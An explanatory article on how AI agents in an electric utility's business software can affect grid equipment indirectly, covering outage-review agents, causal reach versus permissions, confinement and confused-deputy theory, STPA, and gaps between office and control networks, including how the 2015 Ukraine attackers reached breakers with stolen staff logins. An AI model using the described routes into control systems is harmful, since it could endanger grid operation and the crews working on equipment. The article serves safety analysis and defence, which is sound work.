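# How AI agents in a utility's business systems can affect grid equipment they cannot control

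## What business systems and control systems do, and where AI agents work

An electric utility has two broad kinds of computer systems. Its business systems, often called information technology (IT), are the office software for work management, asset records, scheduling, dispatch and customer data. Its control systems, often called operational technology (OT), are the computers, relays and regulators that monitor or operate physical equipment. In the past two years, utilities and grid operators have begun to add AI agents, mostly in office and planning work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent in a business system cannot open a circuit breaker, but much of what happens to a breaker begins as an entry in a business system, as the following example of an ordinary repair shows.

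### The replacement of a worn switch

A disconnect switch is a hinged metal blade in a substation. When open, it leaves a gap in the circuit that workers can see. It cannot safely interrupt a heavy current, so a sturdier device in the same circuit, the circuit breaker, does that. Suppose a technician on a routine inspection finds that the contacts of one disconnect have worn. The technician adds a note and a photograph to the asset records, a business system that also holds the switch's age, model and repair history.

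A maintenance planner reads the note, ranks the job against the backlog and opens a work order in the work management system. A work order tells a crew what job to do, where to do it, and which steps and precautions to follow. This one also lists the parts needed and the equipment that must be de-energized before anyone touches the switch. So far everything has happened in business systems, and nothing on the grid has changed.

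To make the switch safe to touch, the utility has to take a line out of service. An outage coordinator files an outage request listing the equipment, the start and end times, and how fast the crew could return it to service in an emergency. ("Outage" in this trade includes planned removals that no customer notices.) For high-voltage equipment, the request usually goes to a grid operator, the organisation that supervises the transmission network across several utilities, and engineers there approve, reschedule or refuse it. The scheduling system that holds the request looks like office software, but at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the high-voltage grid in most of California, its contents feed market operations and reliability studies. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, CAISO's technology chief and a senior adviser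 there, compare the review to airport security, since staff have to verify every entry and a single error can be costly.

Once the work is approved, someone in or near the control room writes the switching order, a numbered list of steps for opening, closing, tagging and grounding electrical equipment, and a colleague checks it. The breaker must open before the disconnects on either side of the work, because opening a disconnect under load can draw a dangerous arc. Staff then lock and tag the devices, test that the conductors are dead and connect them to ground. The order is usually stored in switching or outage-management software close to the control systems. The control-room operator follows it to open the breaker by remote command, while field staff work the hand-operated devices and report each step by radio or telephone.

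Meanwhile, a scheduler has used the dispatch system, which is also business software, to assign a crew with the right qualifications. Crew dispatch means assigning field crews to jobs and setting the order in which they do them. For the outages that matter most to the wider grid, the transmission operator must also ask for spoken approval within 30 minutes of the start, under a rule introduced in CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026). RC West is CAISO's reliability coordinator service, which oversees the grid across much of the western United States.

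The crew replaces the switch, and the operator and field staff run the steps in reverse. The crew then reports the new switch's model, rating and normal position. A records clerk updates the asset record, and engineers make the same change in the network model, which the control room's calculations depend on.

### Control systems and the layers above them

The operator sends remote commands through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also collects field measurements, such as voltages, currents and breaker positions, every few seconds. Remote commands work only where the utility has installed the equipment to receive them. Many switches lack this equipment, so crews still drive out to operate them by hand.

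A protective relay measures current and voltage at one place and compares them with settings that an engineer has calculated. If the readings indicate a fault, the relay trips a breaker, often within a tenth of a second, without involving a person or a language model. However, the settings come from engineering files, and someone has to load them.

Engineers usually draw all this as a stack of layers, following the Purdue model of industrial networks, which dates from the early 1990s. Utilities fit their own equipment to it in slightly different ways, but the scheme is roughly this:

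| Level | What sits there at a utility |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Breakers, switches, transformers and their sensors |
| 1 | Protective relays, voltage regulators and other local controllers |
| 2 | Substation computers and the screens on site |
| 3 | The control centre, with SCADA and its analysis software |
| Buffer zone | Servers that pass selected data between office and control centre |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems, email and the connection to the internet |

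An agent in the work management system sits at level 4. Firewalls restrict the traffic between levels, most strictly at the buffer zone, which exists because data has to pass between the business systems and the control systems. Schedules and equipment data go down, and measurements and equipment status come up. The two sides are therefore not separated by an air gap, which is the complete absence of a network connection between two systems.

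### How the control room knows what the grid can bear

SCADA measurements never cover the whole grid, and some of them are wrong. Control-room software therefore calculates a state estimate, a picture of the grid's present voltages and flows that combines incomplete measurements with network records. In the standard method the software looks for the set of voltages x that makes this sum as small as possible:

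Σ [ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ ]²

Here zᵢ is the i-th measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the network model predicts for it if the voltages are x, and σᵢ is the usual error of that meter. More accurate meters have a smaller σᵢ, so their measurements count for more. The function hᵢ comes from records of which lines exist, their electrical properties, and which switches are closed. If the record for the new disconnect gives the wrong position and no sensor reports the true one, the software fits real measurements to an incorrect model of the grid. With enough other measurements nearby, the mismatch shows up as large leftover errors and an engineer can find it, but with few it may not show up.

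The software uses the state estimate to check whether the grid meets the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. It simulates the loss of each line, transformer and generator in turn and recalculates the flows. Engineers call each such loss a contingency.

Planned work can break the rule even when no one loses power. For example, a town that needs 180 megawatts might be supplied by three identical lines that can each carry 100. If one fails, the other two can carry 200, so the grid meets the rule. If one line is instead taken out for the switch replacement, the lights stay on because the other two are enough. But if another line then failed, the last one could carry only 100 of the 180 megawatts needed, so the grid no longer meets the rule during the work. The engineer who reviews the outage request should refuse it or move it to a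 night when demand is below 100 megawatts.

Operators treat these calculated losses as seriously as real ones. At the May 2026 readiness meeting, CAISO staff listed as one of their grounds for declaring a transmission emergency that the next credible contingency would cause an unplanned loss of more than 300 megawatts of load, even if none has been lost yet. When RC West finds the grid in what it calls an insecure operating state, it has 30 minutes to correct the problem, and one of the first measures in its procedure is to pause scheduled outages in the area. The maintenance schedule therefore affects whether the grid stays within its limits.

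### What agents do in late 2026

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of an agent as a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about the next step, acts by calling a tool or issuing a command, stores the result and repeats until some condition ends the run. When a chatbot answers one question, its user has a natural point to check the answer. In an agent's loop, errors can build up from one round to the next, and some actions cannot be undone. The consequences depend on the agent's tools. An agent that can only search documents can mislead a reader, while one with write access to work orders can change what a crew receives.

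The best-documented case is CAISO's review of outage requests. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators in several departments read the requests, find past records and procedures, enter figures into the grid software and calculate the effect. By mid-2025 CAISO was piloting Genie, a set of agents that the software supplier Open Access Technology International (OATI) built for this review after meetings with more than 200 CAISO staff. One agent scans requests and their free-text notes for terms from CAISO's operating dictionary and flags possible discrepancies. Others look for similar past outages or assemble a nightly summary. In July 2025 operators were still testing four agents one at a time because, OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur said, AI systems can hallucinate, meaning that they produce confident statements with no basis. Abdul-Rahman and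 Gopinathan wrote that year that Genie's suggestions would remain advisory and operators would still make the final decision.

*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that Genie was "live in a production environment" by 2026. This is a vendor's account, because Khuhro, who wrote it, is a senior vice president at the supplier, OATI. The paper covers a panel on field experience at the 2026 general meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, the power engineers' professional body, where Gopinathan presented CAISO's work. In Khuhro's account, a workflow agent writes the nightly analysis of outages, an advisor agent answers questions about procedures with citations, and a third agent watches critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. Other agents start automatically when an event triggers them.

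RC West receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Khuhro estimates that reviewing each day's outages takes around 40 hours of analyst time. OATI reports that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, but that is computing time and is not comparable with the hours analysts spend reading and judging requests. Khuhro does not say how many hours analysts have spent on reviews since Genie was introduced, or what share of faulty requests it misses. Latitude Media reported in 2025 that the project would first be measured by staff time, so someone may well have recorded the analyst hours.

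CAISO has been more cautious in its descriptions. In May 2026 its managers told the readiness meeting that RC West was "testing a new AI tool" to monitor next-day capacity in each balancing area, the territory in which one operator matches supply to demand. Khuhro lists such a capacity view as live. Both statements can be true if the view left testing between May and the panel, and the nightly outage report may have gone into use earlier. The evidence suggests that agents summarise and screen outages at CAISO every day, though this rests on the supplier's word. Neither organisation has described an agent with authority to approve an outage.

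Genie still affects what the reviewer sees. In an example Thakur gave Latitude Media, an operator has 200 outages to evaluate and hundreds of procedure documents, and the system picks out the three documents that matter and the relevant paragraphs in them. If it picks the wrong documents, the operator decides without having read the right ones. When someone at the panel asked about such misses, part of the answer was that people remain a second line of defence. Reviewers can catch a miss only if they also look at what Genie has not flagged.

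Two other speakers on the panel described work at an earlier stage. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is designing a shared data layer for grid agents because, in Anderson's view, language models have a limited grasp of formal grid models, invent data categories and sometimes ignore instructions. Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, distinguished AI that automates paperwork, such as reports, plans and studies, from AI that suggests what an operator should do. Singhvi thinks people who confuse the two end up disappointed. Utilities seldom make this distinction in their announcements, so it is useful to keep in mind when reading them.

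Utilities have published much less than CAISO. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026) reports that in September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered the companies it oversees to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, because "the actual extent and scope" of AI in their operations was unclear. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI in customer service, in inspection and mapping, and to find potential equipment problems early. These systems are in use, and a defect that software flags can start a work order just as the technician's note did. But the company did not say that any of them is an agent, and a program that picks out corroded parts in photographs is usually much simpler than an agent.

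The finance chief of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, told reporters in September 2026 that the utility would use agentic AI to "execute multi-step processes autonomously". The utility declined to tell Utility Dive which processes; the uses it has named are load forecasting and financial planning. Across the industry, the use of AI to rank maintenance is further along. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that AI already supports this work, though uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. Much of this may be conventional prediction software rather than agents.

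According to project slides in EPRI's library, Southern California Edison's assistant, Orca, uses company documents to answer questions, and its first users are staff at the command centre for the grid's telecommunications. The utility hopes Orca will speed up repairs and improve notes and logs, and it eventually wants to use it across the business. The slides list these as goals and expected benefits, so Orca is closer to a pilot than a proven tool.

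Calling out crews would bring an agent closest to the field, but the public evidence for this use consists of plans and sales material. NextEra Energy (2025), one of the largest US power companies, announced with Google Cloud that agents would predict equipment trouble and schedule "the right crew at the right time", with a first commercial product due by mid-2026. Smith (2026), in the Google Cloud article *Resilient, Reliable, Ready*, presents the resulting product as a suite called Optos and describes a tool that coordinates generation, fuel, maintenance, trading and storage, but does not mention crews. The evidence on drafting and managing work orders is no stronger. Microsoft's *DTECH 2026* (2026), an overview of a utility trade show, describes "growing interest" in agents that span planning, operations and field work. It also describes a combination of Hitachi Energy's asset-management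 software with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but names no utility that runs either.

Switching recommendations are at the research and demonstration stage. Amazon Web Services (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, advertises a control-room "co-operator" that would set out risks and options and leave the decision to a person. Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, has built GridMind, a research system that runs grid analyses and recommends actions to operators. Its researchers call the test results promising. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows a tool that uses a locally hosted AI model to help interpret SCADA alarms. In July 2026, PNNL, Anderson's laboratory, described a new partnership supporting the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's AI research programme, and argued that control rooms need tools that organise data so that a person can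 act on it (PNNL, 2026). In these accounts, CAISO, OATI, Consolidated Edison, Santee Cooper and NextEra do not describe an agent that writes switching orders for live equipment.

The agents in daily use mostly summarise, search and flag, and those that companies have announced or advertised would also schedule crews and recommend actions. Both kinds work at points on the worn switch's path where someone further along relies on their output. A list of an agent's permissions, the actions it may take directly, therefore leaves out most of its causal reach, which is everything its outputs can bring about through people, records and machines. Whoever approves such an agent also needs to know who or what would act next on a wrong output, and what could happen to equipment, or to the people working on it, before someone notices.

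## Defining the reach of an agent that has no access to equipment

In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, an agent's only permission is to set the priority of maintenance tickets for a utility's 200 circuit breakers. It cannot write work orders, contact crews or reach the control systems. A breaker has a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year if it is maintained on time and a 2% chance if its maintenance is late. If all 200 are maintained on time, the utility can expect 200 × 0.005 = 1 failure a year.

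Suppose the agent misjudges 20 tickets and marks them as low priority. The planner schedules by priority, so crews do not get to those breakers that year, and the expected number of failures becomes

180 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.3

If the mistake recurs every year, the utility will have roughly one extra breaker failure every three years. A failed breaker may not open when a relay detects a fault, in which case breakers further away have to open and more customers lose power. An auditor checking the access log would find only 20 edits to a ticket field, all within the agent's permissions, and no contact with any equipment.

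The utility would not quickly notice the mistake from the failure count either. Over 30 years it should expect about 30 failures without the mistake and 39 with it, and a count of that size often varies by five or six by chance. US reliability rules include a test of whether a computer system could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and this harm is far too slow to meet it.

### Permission and authority

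The important effects in this example all occur after the agent uses its one permission. Miller and Shapiro's 2003 paper *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority, which covers all the effects a program can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he never had permission. Bob's authority therefore depends on who has permission to do what, which Miller and Shapiro call the arrangement of permissions, and on how Alice behaves.

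This gives an analyst two ways to set a ceiling on the agent's authority. One is to look only at the arrangement and assume that every program will pass on whatever it can. In the breaker example, the agent could then defer all 200 tickets, for 4.0 expected failures a year. The other is to take some of the programs' behaviour into account. If the scheduling software never lets more than 20 breakers be deferred in a year, the ceiling falls to 1.3 expected failures. Miller and Shapiro complain that work in formal security had covered only arrangement for 30 years, which is safe but ignores programs that exist to restrain other programs. The lower ceiling is more useful, but it is only as reliable as the evidence that the scheduling software enforces the limit.

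They also write, "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." At a utility, the IT department sees an agent's edit to a field, the maintenance department sees the same edit as a postponed job, and the control room has a breaker that is slightly less likely to work. Each department would list different permissions for the agent, but the agent can bring about the same effects whichever list is used.

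Causal reach is broader than authority as Miller and Shapiro define it. Their analysis covers only influence through openly permitted channels, and it stops at the devices that connect a computer to the outside world, so it leaves out the planner, the crew and the breaker.

### What confinement can prevent

Engineers often respond to an untrustworthy program by confining it. The classic account is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer running a service that somebody else wrote. The confinement problem is to prevent the service from passing the customer's data to the service's owner. Some of the leaks Lampson describes are very indirect, since a service could encode information in the bill it sends or in how heavily it loads the computer.

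The simplest remedy, which Lampson calls total isolation, forbids the service to call any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. A more workable rule requires any program the service calls to be either trusted or itself confined.

Confinement does not solve the breaker problem, because the agent leaks nothing and instead gives a wrong maintenance priority through the channel the utility built for its answers. Lampson mentions that a service "may not perform as advertised", but sets this harm aside because he sees no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He adds that the customer will at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence. Such evidence helps less with maintenance priorities, since a wrong "low" looks the same as a correct one.

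A utility also cannot simply extend the rule about called programs to people. It would have to trust or confine the planner who reads the ticket, and then the crew. Confining them would mean keeping them away from the breakers, and the mistake got through because they were trusted with the tickets.

Lampson also suggests a less strict compromise, limiting how much information can leak. This works for protecting secrets, because a few leaked bits are usually worth little, but it doesn't work for limiting an agent's influence. Deciding whether to defer each of 200 breakers takes only 200 bits, about as much as 25 typed characters. Even if a utility restricted the agent to those decisions, the agent could still raise expected failures from 1.0 to 4.0 a year.

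### Why a useful adviser must interfere

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a definition that covers any effect one group of users has on what another group sees. They model a system as a machine whose users issue commands and receive outputs. Let w be a sequence of commands, and let w∖G be the same sequence with all the commands from group G deleted. Group G is noninterfering with group H if, for every possible w and every user u in H,

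output(w, u) = output(w∖G, u)

Group G does not interfere with group H if nobody in H can tell whether G has done anything. Goguen and Meseguer intended the definition for manual systems as well as computers, so it can cover planners and crews. For the breaker agent, G is the agent and the output is the maintenance each breaker receives. One could test for interference by replaying a year of tickets without the agent's edits. If any breaker's maintenance date would have been different, the agent interferes.

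An advisory agent that passes the noninterference test is useless. Suppose Y(a) is what happens on the grid when the agent gives advice a, and Y(0) is what happens when it gives none. Noninterference requires that Y(a) = Y(0) for every a, so the agent's priorities can never change when a job is done, and the grid fares no better with the advice than without it.

The definition applies to every sequence of commands, including those in which the agent is wrong. An agent can therefore fail the test even if it usually saves the planner time by setting the same priorities the planner would have chosen, with no change in how the breakers are treated. Checking each ticket closely enough to catch every mistake would use up most of the time saved, and with less checking some mistakes will affect a breaker. An agent that only formats a monthly report can pass the test, provided nobody schedules maintenance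 from the report.

Noninterference is also a yes-or-no test, so an agent that can delay one job by a day fails it just as an agent that can defer work on all 200 breakers does. Even for ordinary computer security, Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* describe the definition as elegant but possibly difficult to apply to real systems.

A variant of noninterference suits advisers better. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) worked out the mathematics of policies that let one part of a system influence another only through named intermediaries. In the standard example, an encryption device, the text of a message may reach the network only through the encryptor, while the address goes through a separate bypass. A utility's equivalent policy would let a ticket's priority affect a breaker only after the planner has acted on it.

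Engineers can check a rule like this, and it would exclude software that turned the agent's rankings into work orders with nobody in between. But Rushby treats specifying what the go-betweens must do as "a separate problem," so a planner could approve every ticket without reading it and still satisfy the rule.

### The confused deputy

A go-between can also do damage while every access rule works as written. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the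 compiler had permission for the directory, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which authority to use, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. With capabilities, the user could not have made the compiler write to the billing file, because the user would have had to supply a capability for that file and had none.

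An agent that reads notes from one department and edits tickets for another is in the same position as the compiler. So is a planner who has the authority to send a crew and relies on the agent to identify which breaker needs one. Capabilities could help with the agent, because a utility could give it references to only the 200 tickets instead of letting it log in with a planner's account and all of that account's permissions. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, have since formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

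None of this would have prevented the 20 deferrals. The agent had legitimate access to each of those tickets and used it for the intended purpose, but it was wrong about the breakers. Capabilities limit which records an agent can access, but someone still has to find out how each record can affect grid equipment.

### Drawing the routes from a ticket to a breaker

Causal influence diagrams are one way to find out. A diagram of this kind has nodes for the agent's decision, for the facts of the situation, and for the quantity that the agent is trying to maximise, which the literature calls its utility. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used the diagrams to find which information and which points of influence need extra protection. If the utility company tells the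 ticket agent to keep monthly maintenance costs down, the routes look like this:

- ticket priority → planner's schedule → jobs done this month → monthly cost
- ticket priority → planner's schedule → maintenance date → breaker condition → breaker failure

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for whether an agent might have a reason to influence something. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a node X if choosing its effect on X separately from all its other effects would change its expected score under every optimal policy. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. "Jobs done this month" is on such a path but "breaker failure" is not, so this agent has no incentive to make breakers fail or to keep them working.

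That does not make the breakers safe, because the test excludes side effects by design. To judge reach, an analyst should simply use the same diagram to find everything downstream of the agent's decision, which includes breaker failure whatever the agent is trying to achieve. The incentive test is still useful for design, because if the company adds the cost of failures to the agent's score, a path runs from the decision through breaker failure to the score, and the agent has a reason to prevent failures.

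The analyst has to know which arrows belong in the diagram, because the method doesn't identify missing ones. The arrows also don't show the size of an effect, so the diagram is the same whether a deferral raises a breaker's yearly risk to 2% or to 0.6%. Everitt and Carey's team acknowledge both limits, and add that the diagrams don't easily represent causal links that change over time. Such a link changes, for example, when a planner checks each ranking at first but later stops.

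In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the agent's language model draws its own diagram from its instructions and available actions, consults it before each step, and may revise it. On 4,050 tests involving harmful computer code, an agent running on GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with a diagram, compared with 31% with an ordinary safety prompt and 18% with neither. With a diagram, it still caused the harm in 42% of the tests. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these rates are out of date.

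A more lasting problem is that Hahm and colleagues' software checks the diagram's structure, such as whether it has loops or disconnected parts, but not whether its arrows are correct. If an agent does not know how the planner uses priorities, its diagram could omit the route to the breaker and still pass the check.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that includes people and procedures in the system diagram from the start. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the breakers, one hazard would be a breaker staying in service when it can no longer be relied on to interrupt a fault.

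The analyst then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues instructions and receives feedback. It bases its decisions on a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. Here, the maintenance manager sets the agent's goals, the agent ranks tickets for the planner, the planner sends crews, and the crews work on the breakers. Inspection results and failure reports go back up the chain as feedback. The relays and the control-room operator belong to a second loop, which acts on the same breakers and depends on the maintenance loop to keep them working.

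The drawing shows functional links rather than physical ones, so it still includes a route from the ticket software to the breaker even though no network connects them. Leveson and Thomas count "managers assigning priorities" as a form of control, and assigning priorities is all the agent does. They do not assume that instructions are obeyed, so an instruction that the planner sometimes ignores still belongs in the analysis.

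Next, the analyst takes each instruction and asks how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, which they describe as provably complete. For the ticket agent they might be filled in as follows:

| How an instruction can be unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it | The agent leaves a ticket at normal priority after an inspection finds that the breaker opens slowly |
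| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | The agent marks a ticket as low priority when the breaker is already overdue |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent raises the priority after the planner has settled the season's outages |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A deferral meant for one month stays in force for a year |

The last step in STPA is to look for reasons why each of these could happen. This leads analysts to ask questions that a review of permissions would not, such as whether the agent ever learns what happened to the breakers it deferred. If failure reports go to the engineers and not to the agent, its information about the breakers can stay wrong for years.

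According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA found everything that older methods found, and more. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. STPA also does not estimate likelihood. It is based on the worst case, and would list the deferral of one little-used breaker alongside the deferral of 20 important ones. The estimate that failures rise from 1.0 to 1.3 therefore has to come from maintenance records.

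The most important choice is where to draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise including whatever its designers have some control over. A software team might reasonably take that to mean the ticket system. The team's diagram would then contain no breakers, so the team would find no hazard to them.

### Is this any different from an office worker?

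Every office worker at a utility has this kind of reach. A clerk who wrongly defers the same 20 tickets causes the same 0.3 extra failures a year, and human errors in paperwork have led to accidents. One might ask why a utility that trusts its clerks to set priorities should treat an agent differently.

The objection is right about reach, which depends on the position, whether a person or an agent fills it. But utilities designed their checks around people, who work slowly and tend to make different mistakes. At the speed OATI reports for Genie, CAISO's outage-review system, an agent could re-rank all 200 breakers in just over three minutes. A clerk would take hours, and a colleague might ask in the meantime why so many jobs were being delayed. The agent could also rank transformers and lines in every district on the same day.

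*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". This is a vendor's opinion rather than a measurement, though the point about speed needs little evidence.

Correlated error is the more serious difference, and it does not show up in an average. Suppose ten clerks each rank 20 breakers and wrongly defer a tenth of them through unrelated mistakes. Together they defer about 20 a year, seldom fewer than 12 or more than 28, and expected failures stay close to 1.3. Now suppose one agent ranks all 200, with a one-in-ten chance each year of misreading a rule and deferring every ticket. The long-run average is still 1.3, but expected failures are 1.0 in nine years out of ten and 4.0 in the other.

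A more likely mistake would affect one model of breaker. Utilities often install the same model throughout a substation, so the neglected breakers would be close together. The N-1 rule covers the loss of a single component, but not two neighbouring breakers failing in the same week.

However, a shared mistake is easier to fix once someone notices it. Correcting one instruction can fix all 200 tickets, whereas the clerks' mistakes have to be corrected one at a time. An agent might also make fewer mistakes than the clerks. Nobody seems to have published error rates for both at this job, but a utility could measure them by having each rank the same old tickets, then counting the wrong deferrals and checking how many fall on neighbouring breakers.

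## Testing whether business and control networks are separate

The breaker example is based on the assumption that the ticket agent has no network route to the control systems. A utility has to test that assumption before relying on it. If a route exists, a faulty agent could affect equipment within seconds, before any planner or crew could notice the mistake.

### What to look for

The newest official guidance is *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the departments of War, Energy and State. "Zero trust" means checking every request, even from inside the network, and designing on the assumption that an intruder has already got in. The guide is about attackers, but an AI agent could mistakenly use the same connections an attacker would. Separate principles from December 2025 cover AI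 in control systems.

A check starts with an inventory of the devices, software and communications on the control side. Control-side staff build it mostly by listening to traffic already on the network. The usual office method is to send test traffic to every device and see which ones respond, but CISA warns that this can knock old control equipment offline. Automated tools may detect only part of a heavily divided network, so someone who knows the site has to fill in the rest. Engineers then mark the boundaries between functions and look for anything that crosses them. CISA's advice covers each item below, though not as a single checklist. The last column applies each item to an agent in the work management system.

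| What staff look for | What CISA advises | What a finding means for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data links between the two sides | Send data mostly outward from the control side and keep inbound traffic to a minimum | Whatever the agent writes in a field that travels inward can reach control-room software |
| Remote access | Route it through one hardened computer, with a second login factor | If the agent's computer or account can open a session, the agent may be able to operate equipment |
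| Shared accounts | Keep separate login directories for the two sides | The agent's login may also work on control-side machines |
| Removable media | Verify the signatures on files and keep a record of who uses drives | A file the agent wrote can arrive on a control computer without a network link |
| Vendor connections | Limit and monitor them | A supplier may act on the agent's output through a route the utility does not watch |
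| Dependence on business data | Design each zone to keep running without outside networks | If the agent or its records fail, operators may have to stop work |

Shared accounts are easy to miss because they do not appear on a diagram of cables and firewalls. If the IT department runs the ticket agent under an account in the company-wide directory, and a server in the buffer zone accepts logins from that directory, the agent can log in to that server even though nobody meant to allow it. A list of the agent's software tools would not show this access.

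Vendor connections may be missing from the utility's records. ICS-CERT (2011), then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, reported that many suppliers left themselves a remote connection for maintenance. Dragos (2025), an industrial security company, republished survey figures from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, showing that 31% of organisations have no central inventory of their remote access points. Those organisations would have to build one before they could say what an agent's account can reach.

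A network scan will not find the last item, dependence on business data. The direct test is to switch the agent off for a day or two and see what stops. For example, a grid operator with RC West's 40 hours of outage reviews a day might adopt a tool like Genie and later cut its reviewers from five to two. If the tool failed for a day, the two reviewers could do only 16 of the 40 hours. The operator would have to postpone most of the planned work or approve it with much less checking.

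### How often the networks are connected

Security assessments have contradicted the claim, once common among engineers, that an air gap separates business and control networks. In May 2011 Sean McGurk, a cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a US House subcommittee that the department had conducted hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies and had never found the control network separate from the business network. Assessors found 11 direct connections on average and, in extreme cases, up to 250.

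The companies were not a random sample, because the department's assessments were voluntary and a company that suspects a problem is more likely to request an assessment. Still, finding no separate networks is informative, because if even 1.5% of such companies had had one, 200 assessments would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. McGurk's figures are weaker evidence of how dangerous the connections were, because a "direct connection" could be a link that carries only meter readings to a billing database or one that lets an office computer send commands.

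That year the control-systems engineer Eric Byres called air-gap protection the leading myth in industrial security. He argued that a control system needs software patches, corrected control logic and new manuals, and if these can't arrive over a network connection, someone will carry them in on a USB drive or a laptop. Those routes are harder to manage than a network connection and can carry the same malicious software.

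*Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), a reply to Byres, argues that true air gaps survive in the most sensitive control systems. It argues that elsewhere a one-way gateway, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, provides most of the benefit while still giving the business its live data. The writer had just joined Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells these gateways, but the technical point is sound, and CISA also lists such devices among its recommended tools.

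If a gateway only sends data out of the control network, an agent in the business systems could read a breaker's status but could not send anything back over that link. Outage schedules and equipment data still need a route into the control network, and that route is the one to inspect most closely.

Recent figures are not enough to determine how many control networks are separate today. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security vendor Forescout, which found that industrial and medical devices often share a network segment with other company equipment. The 13% is a share of segments rather than companies, and it does not show how many of the other 87% would accept a command from an office computer.

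SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) describes a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, in which more than one in five organisations had suffered a security incident in the past year. Half of the incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, yet only 13% of organisations had fully put in place advanced controls on remote access, such as recording sessions or approving them in real time. A year later, the share of organisations with an incident had risen to a third, the largest one-year jump SANS has recorded, according to Muncaster's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Some of the rise may come from different respondents or from organisations looking harder for incidents. The surveys also cover many industries, so the rate for electric utilities could be higher or lower.

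### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Colonial Pipeline

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Dean Turner of the security company Symantec told the same U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee that it was the first publicly known threat to target industrial control systems. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, but Stuxnet could spread through removable drives. The usual explanation is that someone carried it in on one, probably without knowing.

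Staff at a utility may carry files to control computers in the same way, including files that an agent helped to write. Verifying signatures, as CISA advises, would stop a file that a stranger had planted or altered, but not a file of wrong relay settings that an engineer had accepted from an agent and signed. A signature shows only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier, obtained staff login details, and used them to reach the control systems through remote access set up for employees. A firewall does little to stop someone who appears to be a legitimate user. An agent running under one of those employees' accounts would have had the same access, even if no one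 intended it to.

The Ukrainian companies restored power by sending crews to substations to close breakers by hand, and they worked without some of their automation for weeks afterwards. Many industrial sites could not run by hand for long. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. Security chiefs were also more confident than their engineers that the control systems would survive an attack.

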